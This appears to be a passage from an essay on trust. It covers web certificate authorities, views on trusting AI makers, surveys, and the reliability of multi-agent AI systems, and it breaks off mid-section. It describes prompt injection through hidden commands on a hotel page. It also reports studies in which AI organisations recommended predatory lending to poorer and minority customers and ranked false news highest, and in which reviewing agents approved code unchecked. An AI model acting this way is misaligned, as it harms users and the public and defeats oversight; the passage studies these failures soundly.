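### Web certificates and the DigiNotar breach

Szabo considered certificate authorities the weak point of internet security, but they spare web users from having to judge each website themselves. A browser's maker approves a list of authorities, the authorities check the sites, and the user only has to choose a browser. By the same count as for firms and regulators, putting 100 authorities between 1,000 users and 10,000 websites would cut the number of trust relationships from 10 million to 11,100.

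This count leaves out a serious weakness. Browsers traditionally accepted a certificate for any website from any authority on the list. Even if a bank bought its certificate from a careful authority, a thief could impersonate the bank with a certificate from a careless one. If each of 100 authorities had a 1 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. One bad authority was enough to expose everybody, unlike in the mix networks Szabo recommended, where one honest relay is enough to protect the sender.

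DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, failed in this way in 2011. An intruder broke into its systems in June and used them in July to create a false certificate for Google's websites. Anyone who held it and controlled part of the network could pose as Google and read a user's email while the browser showed the connection as secure. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public.

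The fraud came to light seven weeks after the intruder created the certificate, and largely by luck. Google had recently added to its Chrome browser a list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. In late August a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome and asked about it on a public forum. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT later identified 531 false certificates. They also found that the false one for Google had probably reached about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran.

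DigiNotar had passed its audits, but Fox-IT found outdated software, no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, and a weak password that gave access to all the machines that issued certificates. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September. The Dutch government, which had used DigiNotar for its own websites, had to take over the company's operations and find replacements.

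Removing one authority did nothing about the others, so engineers at Google designed a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends the details to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish them, usually within a day. The website presents these promises with its certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. Chrome has required this for all new certificates since 2018, and Apple introduced a similar rule the same year. A bank can now search the logs for certificates in its name and find any it never asked for.

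The logs need protection too, since someone who runs one could try to delete an embarrassing entry. Much of that protection comes from hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. In practice, nobody can alter a piece of data without changing its hash. A log computes a hash for each certificate, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left for the whole log. If anyone removes or alters an old certificate, the final hash changes.

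Checking that a certificate is in the log also takes little computation, because each step halves the number of hashes. A log of about a billion certificates has 30 levels, since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. Someone who knows the final hash needs only 30 others to confirm that a particular certificate is included. The operator could still show different people different versions of the log, but they would discover this if they compared final hashes.

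Under Certificate Transparency, an authority can still issue a false certificate, and a fraudster can use it until somebody notices. Large companies watch the logs closely, but the owner of a small website may never look. The logs are most useful against authorities that have something to lose from discovery. In 2015, Google's engineers found in the logs a certificate for Google's own site that the company had never requested. An authority owned by Symantec, one of the largest companies in the business, had issued it during internal testing. After more problems were found, Google and other browser makers phased out their trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

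### Why web certificates were easier to repair

The people who search certificate logs don't work for the authorities they are checking. Google had its own reasons to look for false Google certificates, and it didn't need Symantec's permission. Boeing's representatives depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors were more independent because they worked for the county, but an inspector who raised an 89 to a 90 pleased the owner and harmed nobody who was likely to complain. The county repeated some inspections at random to catch this, but the cluster of scores at 90 suggests that it didn't catch enough.

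Failures also differ in how easily people can see them. Someone with food poisoning often can't tell which meal caused it, so an undeserved A may never be discovered. Passengers couldn't see the flaw in the MAX until a sensor failed in flight. False certificates were just as hard to find until the logs gave outsiders a record they could search before anyone was harmed. Grade cards similarly let diners judge a franchised restaurant's hygiene by its own grade instead of inferring it from the brand.

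Discovering a checker's failures matters more if the checker can then lose its position. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar quickly because other certificate authorities were ready to replace it. They took much longer to remove Symantec because so many websites depended on its certificates. The FAA has no rival in the United States to take over its work, and Boeing is one of only two companies that make most of the world's large airliners. The strongest pressure on the FAA came from foreign regulators, who had usually accepted its judgment about American planes. European officials did their own review before letting the MAX fly again.

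Three cases can't establish a general rule. The web's solution has also moved some of the trust to the browser makers. Google makes the most widely used browser, runs some of the logs and now has its own certificate authority, so it helps to police a market it also competes in. A user who dislikes Google's decisions can switch to Firefox, whose maker keeps a separate list of authorities, but few people choose a browser for that reason.

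## The view that people should trust AI's makers and regulators, not AI

Some writers think people should rely on AI's makers and regulators, much as web users rely on browser makers and certificate authorities so that they don't have to judge each website. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice would want to know who built it, which laws the builders must follow and who would pay if the advice harmed her, but she wouldn't need an opinion about the chatbot's character.

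### A service that sounds like a friend

In a talk at Harvard in September 2023, Schneier argued that people will mistake AI services for friends and that companies will take advantage of this. Companies already encourage customers to feel they have a relationship with a brand, for instance through mascots. A chatbot makes it easier to mistake a company's service for a friend because it talks like a person, and people tend to assume that things are the same on the inside as on the surface. But a chatbot is a technical system that a company built for profit. Schneier considers its humanlike manner a choice by the companies, which could have made their products feel more like search engines.

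He calls such services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user while also working for their owners. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to find her a hotel. One hotel charges $200, and an equally good one charges $230 but pays the AI company a $20 commission. If the company has set up the assistant to favour the second hotel, it gains $20 and she pays $30 more than she needed to. A search page might show her both prices, but in a conversation she may see only one recommendation, with a plausible reason for it. Schneier also expects assistants to learn a great deal about their users' moods and habits, which would give companies more to exploit. Some people will have to use these services even if they don't trust them.

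He wants governments to require companies to disclose how they train their AI, limit spying and manipulation, and set penalties large enough to change behaviour. If investigators rarely noticed biased recommendations, the penalty for one would have to be much larger than the $20 commission, as with the mechanic who skips a check.

Schneier thinks many governments are making a mistake by regulating AI systems rather than the people behind them. The distinction is less sharp in practice. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, places duties on the companies that supply or use AI systems, but those duties depend on what the system does.

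In his 2023 talk, Schneier also proposed that those who hold people's data should have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in a client's best interests. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have similar duties because they need unusual access to their clients' affairs. Schneier thought AI assistants made the proposal more urgent. An AI company with such a duty would have to recommend the $200 room. A fiduciary duty can cover situations that rule-makers didn't foresee, but a court may then have to decide what the user's best interests were. It also does little for anyone else, so an assistant that served only a landlord's interests might help him mislead his tenants.

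Schneier's 2025 article repeats his proposal for "public models", but not the fiduciary proposal. Universities, non-profit groups or governments would build these AI systems, and individuals could run them and build on them. Companies would still sell their own AI, but they would face a competitor that was accountable to voters. A public model wouldn't earn a commission from the hotel. But voters would have to judge the government behind it, and Schneier admits that governments already have a lot of trouble regulating corporations.

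### Four answers to what people should trust

In *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argues that trust in AI isn't the right goal. She describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Software is not a person's peer, so in her view nobody can trust it. She thinks nobody should need to, because engineers can build AI so that outsiders can find out how likely it is to do its job and who is responsible when it fails.

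Bryson argues that AI's complexity doesn't prevent societies from holding its makers to account. Human brains, she says, are far harder to inspect than any machine people have built, yet societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by requiring records of who did what and why. AI developers could likewise record who wrote the code, which data they used and how they tested the result. If they couldn't show that they had taken proper care, they would be liable for the harm. She held up driverless cars as a model, writing that within a week of every fatal crash, the world had known what the car had sensed and why it had acted as it did.

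Such records are useful only if the company hands them over. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

Bryson also opposes making AI systems legally responsible for what they do. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and she saw no way to build AI that could be deterred like that. A company could blame its AI and avoid paying, much as Shapiro's swindlers hid behind insurers with no assets.

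*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) begins with people who never chose to use AI, such as a job applicant whose application goes through screening software. She may not know that the software exists, so she can't judge whether it is fair. She also couldn't judge all the other systems that affect her. Knowles and Richards argue that the public can meaningfully trust only "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for AI and the resources for enforcing them. They explicitly exclude the companies that make or use AI. If a company's AI proves untrustworthy, that counts as a failure of the institution, because the rules should have prevented it.

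Knowles and Richards draw on Giddens to argue that such an institution needs recognisable signs of trustworthy AI, visible penalties for breaking the rules, and officials who can impose them. Developers would document their systems for expert auditors, whose decisions would build up into something like case law. Knowles and Richards doubt that explaining the inner workings of AI to the public would help, and think it could even reduce trust by suggesting that people have to check the systems themselves. They would rather the authorities announce when they have found a harmful system and stopped its use.

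One risk of this advice is that a certificate on a company's website might reassure the job applicant even if nobody has examined the software. Knowles and Richards want the auditors to be independent because they recognise that companies could use documentation to whitewash their products.

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, stay closer to ordinary speech by accepting that AI can be trustworthy, but only if "AI" means a complex system within a larger organisation and the organisation uses it to help decide whether people qualify for some benefit or harm, such as a loan. They want to avoid the results they find in earlier accounts, which either limit trustworthiness to full moral agents, so that it makes no sense to speak of trustworthy AI, or equate it with reliability, so that even a hammer can be trustworthy.

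Purves and colleagues therefore set three conditions. The system must be competent at its task, respond to the morally important facts of the case, and offer public evidence of both. A lending system might fail the second condition if it predicted defaults accurately but ignored proof that an applicant had missed her payments because of a bank error.

The four positions give different advice to someone whose bank uses an AI model to assess her loan application.

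| | What the applicant should trust |
|---|---|
| Schneier | The bank's service, if the law makes the bank and the model's developer behave reliably |
| Bryson | Nothing, because she should be able to learn how often the model is wrong and who must answer for it |
| Knowles and Richards | The rules for AI and the people who enforce them |
| Purves and colleagues | The bank's whole lending system, including the model |

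They disagree most clearly about a careful bank in a country with no AI laws. Under Purves and colleagues' conditions, the applicant could trust the bank's lending system if the bank published good evidence. Knowles and Richards would say she was relying on one company's goodwill, which they consider insufficient for public trust. Schneier would expect the bank to be only as moral as the law and its reputation required. Bryson would ask whether the applicant could hold anyone liable.

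Knowles and Richards discuss a case in which a model is biased but staff correct its errors. They conclude that the system as a whole could be trustworthy even though the AI in it is not. Staff can also make a system untrustworthy by misusing an accurate model.

### Why an accountable company can still have unreliable AI

Programmers write the instructions for ordinary software themselves. To make a chatbot, developers instead train a model, which means a computer adjusts it automatically on large amounts of data until it performs well. Duenser and Douglas point out in *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) that such a system's behaviour depends on its training data, so it may be more likely than other software to do things its developers didn't anticipate. They still hold the developers ethically responsible. But they distinguish trust in a technology from trust in its supplier, because people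 can rely on a product while distrusting the company that makes it. So people can also have good reason to trust a company whose product then fails them.

Liability gives a company a reason to fix its AI, but not the ability to. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year, and in one out of every 10,000 it gives advice that costs the user $5,000. If the company has to compensate all 100 of these users, it pays $500,000 a year, so it will spend $300,000 on a method that prevents the errors. But if nobody knows of such a method, and the chatbot earns more than $500,000 a year, the company will pay the damages and keep running the chatbot, which will be no more reliable than before.

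Compensation also has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 million. Purely selfish owners would therefore spend no more than $1 million a year to remove the risk.

Bryson's own point about deterrence adds another difficulty. When a regulator fines an airline for poor maintenance, the airline can threaten to dismiss careless mechanics, which gives them a reason to take more care. An AI company can put pressure on its engineers, but if Bryson is right that AI can't feel the threat, the company can't put the same pressure on the model. The engineers have to find a technical way to change the model's behaviour.

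Defenders of the view can reply that an airline can't fully predict its pilots either. It studies their records, gives them tasks they have shown they can do and puts a second pilot in the cockpit. An AI company can test its model, restrict how customers use it and have people review important decisions. This reply works best for a system with one narrow task, such as finding tumours in scans. Bryson wrote in 2018 that people can know how likely AI is to perform its assigned task. But a general chatbot has no single task, and users keep finding new uses for it.

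Testing for rare failures is also difficult. Suppose a company tests its model in 10,000 conversations and sees no serious errors. If the true error rate were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of that result. A model with that error rate would make 30,000 serious errors in 100 million conversations, assuming that real users behave like the testers. Because every copy of a model shares its flaws, many of these errors could happen at once, whereas pilots mostly make their mistakes separately.

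Even a well-intentioned company has to deal with people who attack its AI. Schneier's 2025 article describes "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides commands in material that the AI reads. A hotel's web page could contain hidden commands to recommend the hotel, and an assistant may not be able to distinguish them from its user's request. The AI company has received no commission and may not know that anything is wrong. Schneier therefore calls for security research as well as regulation, and doesn't claim that making companies accountable is enough.

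### Whom people trust in practice

Most people do not share the view of some philosophers that trust in AI is a mistake. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people treat AI as a social partner. In one experiment, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Everett and colleagues stress that such trust may have little to do with whether a system deserves it.

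Surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, suggest that many people trust chatbots more than the institutions meant to control them. Its best-known figure, from its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, is that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes the result as two separate figures, with 58 percent trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusting elected officials to do so. If that is correct, the share who trusted their chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30 to 58 percent.

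Another account of the surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, based on about 1,058 people in 70 countries, reports that 50 percent trusted their chatbot and 38 percent thought AI would make better decisions for them than government representatives. The respondents didn't extend this trust to the companies that build AI. This is close to the confusion Schneier predicted, and it weakens one check on the companies. A firm's reputation protects customers only if they leave when it behaves badly, and customers who like its chatbot may stay whatever they think of the firm.

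Surveys about AI in general find less enthusiasm. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, run with the accounting firm KPMG. More than half of the respondents were unwilling to trust AI.

If trust in institutions carried over to AI, people in countries with more trusted governments should also trust AI more. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, checked this for Denmark and Romania. In spring 2026, 67 percent of Danes but only 25 percent of Romanians tended to trust their parliament. Yet in the KPMG survey, with about 1,000 respondents in each country, Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did, at 4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale. However, the Romanian sample contained more graduates, and two countries are too few to settle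 the question.

The same comparison offers some support for Knowles and Richards, because Romanians also rated the safeguards on AI as more adequate than Danes did (4.2 against 3.7). Lucau and colleagues report that confidence in how organisations develop and regulate AI was the strongest predictor of trust in AI across the whole KPMG survey, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.11 for knowledge and training. Trust in AI may therefore depend on confidence in the institutions that deal with it, even if people's opinion of parliament matters little. But being confident that companies develop AI responsibly is already close to trusting AI, so part of this link may arise because the survey asked nearly the same question twice.

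Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products, and asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and the American ChatGPT. Trust in the government's handling of AI had a correlation of 0.28 with confidence in the models' competence and 0.22 with emotional trust in them, so it accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in the first and 5 percent in the second. The table shows average ratings on a five-point scale, where "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

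| Trust in government on AI | Competence: DeepSeek | Competence: ChatGPT | Emotional trust: DeepSeek | Emotional trust: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

DeepSeek had a clear advantage only among people who trusted the Chinese government, which fits the idea that people trust an AI more when they trust the government overseeing it. But ChatGPT's ratings also rose with trust in the government, and for competence they rose about half as much as DeepSeek's. The Chinese government's reputation is an unlikely reason to trust an American product, so some respondents were probably more trusting in general.

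### Welcoming AI out of distrust

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review, found that people who distrust national institutions tend to be sceptical of AI as well. But someone who thinks officials are corrupt might instead prefer a machine. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) describe two routes to a favourable view of AI. People may expect good institutions to control it ("stewardship") or hope it will replace bad ones ("substitution").

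Researchers analysed World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, not whether people trust it. Among those with an opinion, 57 percent said it was good. The best predictor of a favourable view was a belief that science and technology make the world better. Confidence in institutions was linked to favourable views only among some groups of respondents.

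Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position. The group most favourable to AI, at 62.2 percent, had relatively weak confidence in institutions, while a group with high civic participation and trust in institutions was at 56.4 percent. But within the most favourable group, people with more confidence in institutions liked AI better, so the gap between the two groups is weak evidence that people see AI as a substitute for institutions. Differences between groups also explained less than 1 percent of the variation in opinions, and the survey didn't ask whether people wanted AI to replace anyone.

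More direct evidence for substitution comes from a very small study. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, from checking a historical date to seeking revenge. The students chose an adult 35 percent of the time and AI 28 percent. Those with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. All the students came from one university, and the study measured distrust of people rather than of governments or companies.

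An older American experiment tested the reverse, whether using AI changes how much people trust an institution. For *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) collected 18,758 survey responses in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Average trust in the people who run police precincts was 4.53 on a seven-point scale, but 3.73 when the question mentioned that the precincts used AI. Trust in companies was 0.42 points lower when AI was mentioned. Trust in government agencies, which had the lowest trust without AI, was slightly higher. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust the government less than they trust AI.

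People can think AI would be useful in government without trusting the government to control it well. According to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), which covers 33 countries, more than four in ten people think AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer are confident that governments will provide safeguards such as privacy protection and human oversight.

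## The view that a group of AI agents can be trusted when no single agent is

A company that can't make its AI agents reliable might still be able to build a reliable organisation out of them, just as an airline can be reliable even though its pilots sometimes make mistakes. An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as running a program or sending a message, as well as answer questions. In an AI organisation, several agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. If such an organisation can be trustworthy when none of its agents is, its users only have to judge how its designers put it together.

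The engineer Eric Drexler had this idea by about 1990 and sets it out in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He thinks nobody needs to build advanced AI as a single powerful entity that must have good goals, though people often imagine it that way. Human organisations already achieve things that no individual could, because different people propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and check the results. AI systems could divide the work in the same way, while people chose among the plans. Drexler thinks the group can then be trustworthy even if any system in it might deceive people, as long as the systems are diverse and compete.

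One objection is that the agents might collude against the people they work for. Drexler replies that collusion gets harder the more the agents differ in their knowledge and goals, as it does among auditors and rival firms. He still wants individual agents to behave better, partly because that makes them more useful. His argument is theoretical, and it assumes that designers can easily obtain agents that really differ.

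*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) also argues that designers should learn from human organisations, but it describes several ways agents differ from employees. A firm motivates its staff through contracts and rewards, while an agent's incentives come from whatever its designers specify. Agents also have trouble staying consistent in an assigned role over a long exchange. Xian and colleagues warn that systems of agents are considerably easier to manipulate than single models, partly because such systems are sensitive to defective components.

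### Separating the writer from the checkers

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) tested a small AI organisation that writes documents. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft from a set of sources. Another, the Corroborator, checks the draft's claims against those sources and returns the draft if any claim lacks support. Drafts that pass go to the Critic, which judges the argument without seeing the sources and gives a score from 0 to 100. If the score is below 85, the Composer must revise the draft.

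The Critic works without the sources because a reader who knows them well may not notice that a draft is unclear or only repeats them. Human institutions separate people in similar ways. Banks, for example, forbid their advisers from sharing certain information with their traders, but have to trust both to obey. The Critic can't consult the sources, because the software gives it no way to open them. In this respect, an AI organisation depends less on its members' honesty than a bank does.

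Waites reports on 474 projects. The system completed 327 (69 percent); 86 failed, 60 ended early and one was still running. The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classed 381 (52 percent) as fabricated, meaning that at least one claim in each had no support. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. A completed project cost $0.29 on average.

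These figures show that the Corroborator rejected many drafts, but not how often those rejections were correct. Waites takes the nearly even split between acceptance and rejection as a sign of genuine quality control, but a checker that decided at random would also reject about half. The label "fabricated" was also broad. Six projects in a row received it for descriptions of the system itself, partly because the drafts mentioned real features missing from the documentation. The rise in the Critic's scores is weak evidence too, since the Composer was revising its drafts to satisfy the Critic.

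In one project, the Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research from only a page of search results with titles, authors and snippets. The Corroborator rejected the first draft, which invented the themes, and the second, which pointed out the problem and asked for clarification. The third draft was an accurate list of publications, and the Critic scored it 28. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent anything and suggested four alternatives, and the Critic scored it 85.

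Waites credits the structure with making honesty the best strategy. But the second draft was already honest and did not succeed, and the agents could read theoretical material on institutions, which influenced how they worded the refusal. The study also had no control group, such as a single agent that checked its own drafts. A person supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself. Waites acknowledges these limits and calls for controlled experiments.

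Every agent in the system ran on a Claude 4.5 model from the AI company Anthropic. If those models share a blind spot, the Corroborator may miss the Composer's errors.

### What shared mistakes do to a majority vote

Suppose five reviewers vote on whether a document is sound, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them happen to err together. The probability of this is

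10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. The group is therefore more than ten times as reliable as any of its members.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's errors come from a weakness they all share. In 5 percent of cases, all five are wrong. In the other 95 percent, each errs independently with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, so each is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall. The majority is wrong about 5 percent of the time, and adding more reviewers barely lowers that rate.

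| Number of reviewers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Even a rule requiring all five reviewers to approve a document wouldn't solve the problem, because their shared weakness would still let a bad one through 5 percent of the time. The reviewers' errors need to be independent, as the loans in Diamond's bank do.

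The exact limit depends on how the reviewers' errors are related. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that, in a mathematical setup where a common factor influences every voter, the group's error rate can't fall below a certain minimum, however many AI models vote. If each voter is right 90 percent of the time and the common factor accounts for half of the variation behind their errors, the minimum is about 3.5 percent.

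Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent votes that would carry as much information. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The denominator is the same factor that made losses more variable when the couriers all crossed one bridge. In the example with shared errors, r is 0.47, so five reviewers are worth about 1.7 independent ones. The formula has a ceiling of 1 / r, so even a thousand reviewers would be worth only about 2.1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also derives a ceiling for panels of AI judges with correlated errors.

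### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from similar data and often fail in similar ways, so they are not independent reviewers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another set of questions, the figure was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent at random.

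Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers seem more plausible than others, to people as well as to AI. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so progress may not solve the problem. When they had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

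Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how this affects a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models answered 1,000 questions of each of four kinds. For three kinds, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli also estimated how accurate the models' majority vote would have been if they had erred independently.

| Task | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent | Effective votes |
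|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Which of two AI answers is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The panel never did much better than its best member, although identifying that member required knowing the right answers. On the first set, all nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Using only one model from each company didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

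Some of the questions were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people wasn't necessarily wrong. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. People also share errors, though to a lesser extent. Kohli estimated that groups of ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

The difference between AI and people is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

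One unsound low estimate comes from *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), which values five models' votes at about 1.6 independent evaluations. Its calculation treats all agreement as dependence, including agreement on the right answer, so it would count five perfect models as one.

Some pairs of models fail together more than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, adjusting for wrong answers that every model tends to pick. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing pairs of texts together, since texts with similar patterns compress into less space. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, pairs of models with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared errors, and pairs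 with the least similar writing scored 0.086. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference on its own.

A designer could therefore look for models that fail differently, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting votes, because a correct minority may have the better argument. The outcome then depends on whoever examines the reasoning, which is the regress problem again.

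These results weaken Drexler's case without refuting it. He asks for parts with different knowledge and aims, while most of these studies gave every model the same question and information. Still, the results show that using models from several companies isn't enough to get the diversity he relies on.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

Shared mistakes limit how much a group can improve on its members, but a group can also do worse than a single member working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to AI organisations running on the same model. In each task, the most profitable solution conflicted with the guidelines the model's developer had trained it to follow.

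Ten of the tasks asked for a consultant's proposal. Shen and colleagues based them on real cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies for conduct such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The agents in the AI consultancy had roles such as research director or cost analyst and communicated by email, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to simulate a discussion between them, so that role-playing alone couldn't explain a difference between it and the consultancy.

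The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In the AI software team, a project manager divided up the work and the programmers approved each other's code.

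Shen and colleagues gave each solution a business score and an ethics score. AI graders scored the ethics of the proposals against the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The ethics score for the software depended on how many false articles it recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, the main model in the study, organisations on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents.

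In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 percent. Its data showed that poorer customers and some minority communities were especially profitable because they often refinanced their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. An AI organisation recommended concentrating on areas where households earned less than $45,000 and keeping records to defend the policy against regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

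Refusals like this one explain only part of the difference. Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on the 1-to-7 ethics scale. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without telling them whether a single agent or an organisation had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.38 for organisations and 0.72 for single agents. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters weren't experts in ethics, but their ratings make it unlikely that the gap exists only in the AI graders' scores.

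### How good agents produced bad results

Shen and colleagues read records of the agents' work and identified two causes. One was the division of labour. When a manager split a task into parts, any ethical limit it left out of the instructions for a part tended to be lost. An agent asked only for financial projections produced them without considering who might be harmed, whereas an agent working alone was given the whole problem.

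In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false highest. As a result, 88 percent of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20 percent for a single agent's program, and the recommendations attracted 4.1 million views instead of 2.7 million. This looks more like a mistake than a decision to put profit first, and no agent was in a position to notice it.

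The other cause was that agents with good judgment failed to correct the rest. In the consultancy, agents that raised ethical concerns by email often got no answer, and the others then stopped writing to them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without looking further. One agent had written a fairly balanced method for ranking articles, yet approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

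The gap didn't depend strongly on the organisation's structure. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without.

Changing the model sometimes made a large difference. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics (on a scale from 0 to 1) with Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
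|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap between single agents and organisations nearly closed on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. On news recommendation, both behaved better with Opus 4.5, but they improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. Better training of individual agents can therefore improve a team without making it as good as its members.

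OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organisations, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, so its organisations worked poorly. Claude's constitution may also be an unfair standard for these models. Shen and colleagues found a gap in only some of the scenarios when they graded the models by OpenAI's published guidelines instead.

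The study was designed to test whether such failures can happen, and it provides little evidence of how common they are. Every task contained a conflict between profit and ethics, unlike much ordinary office work.

### Newer models and a partial remedy

Shen and colleagues used only models from 2025. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five tested. Each software team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

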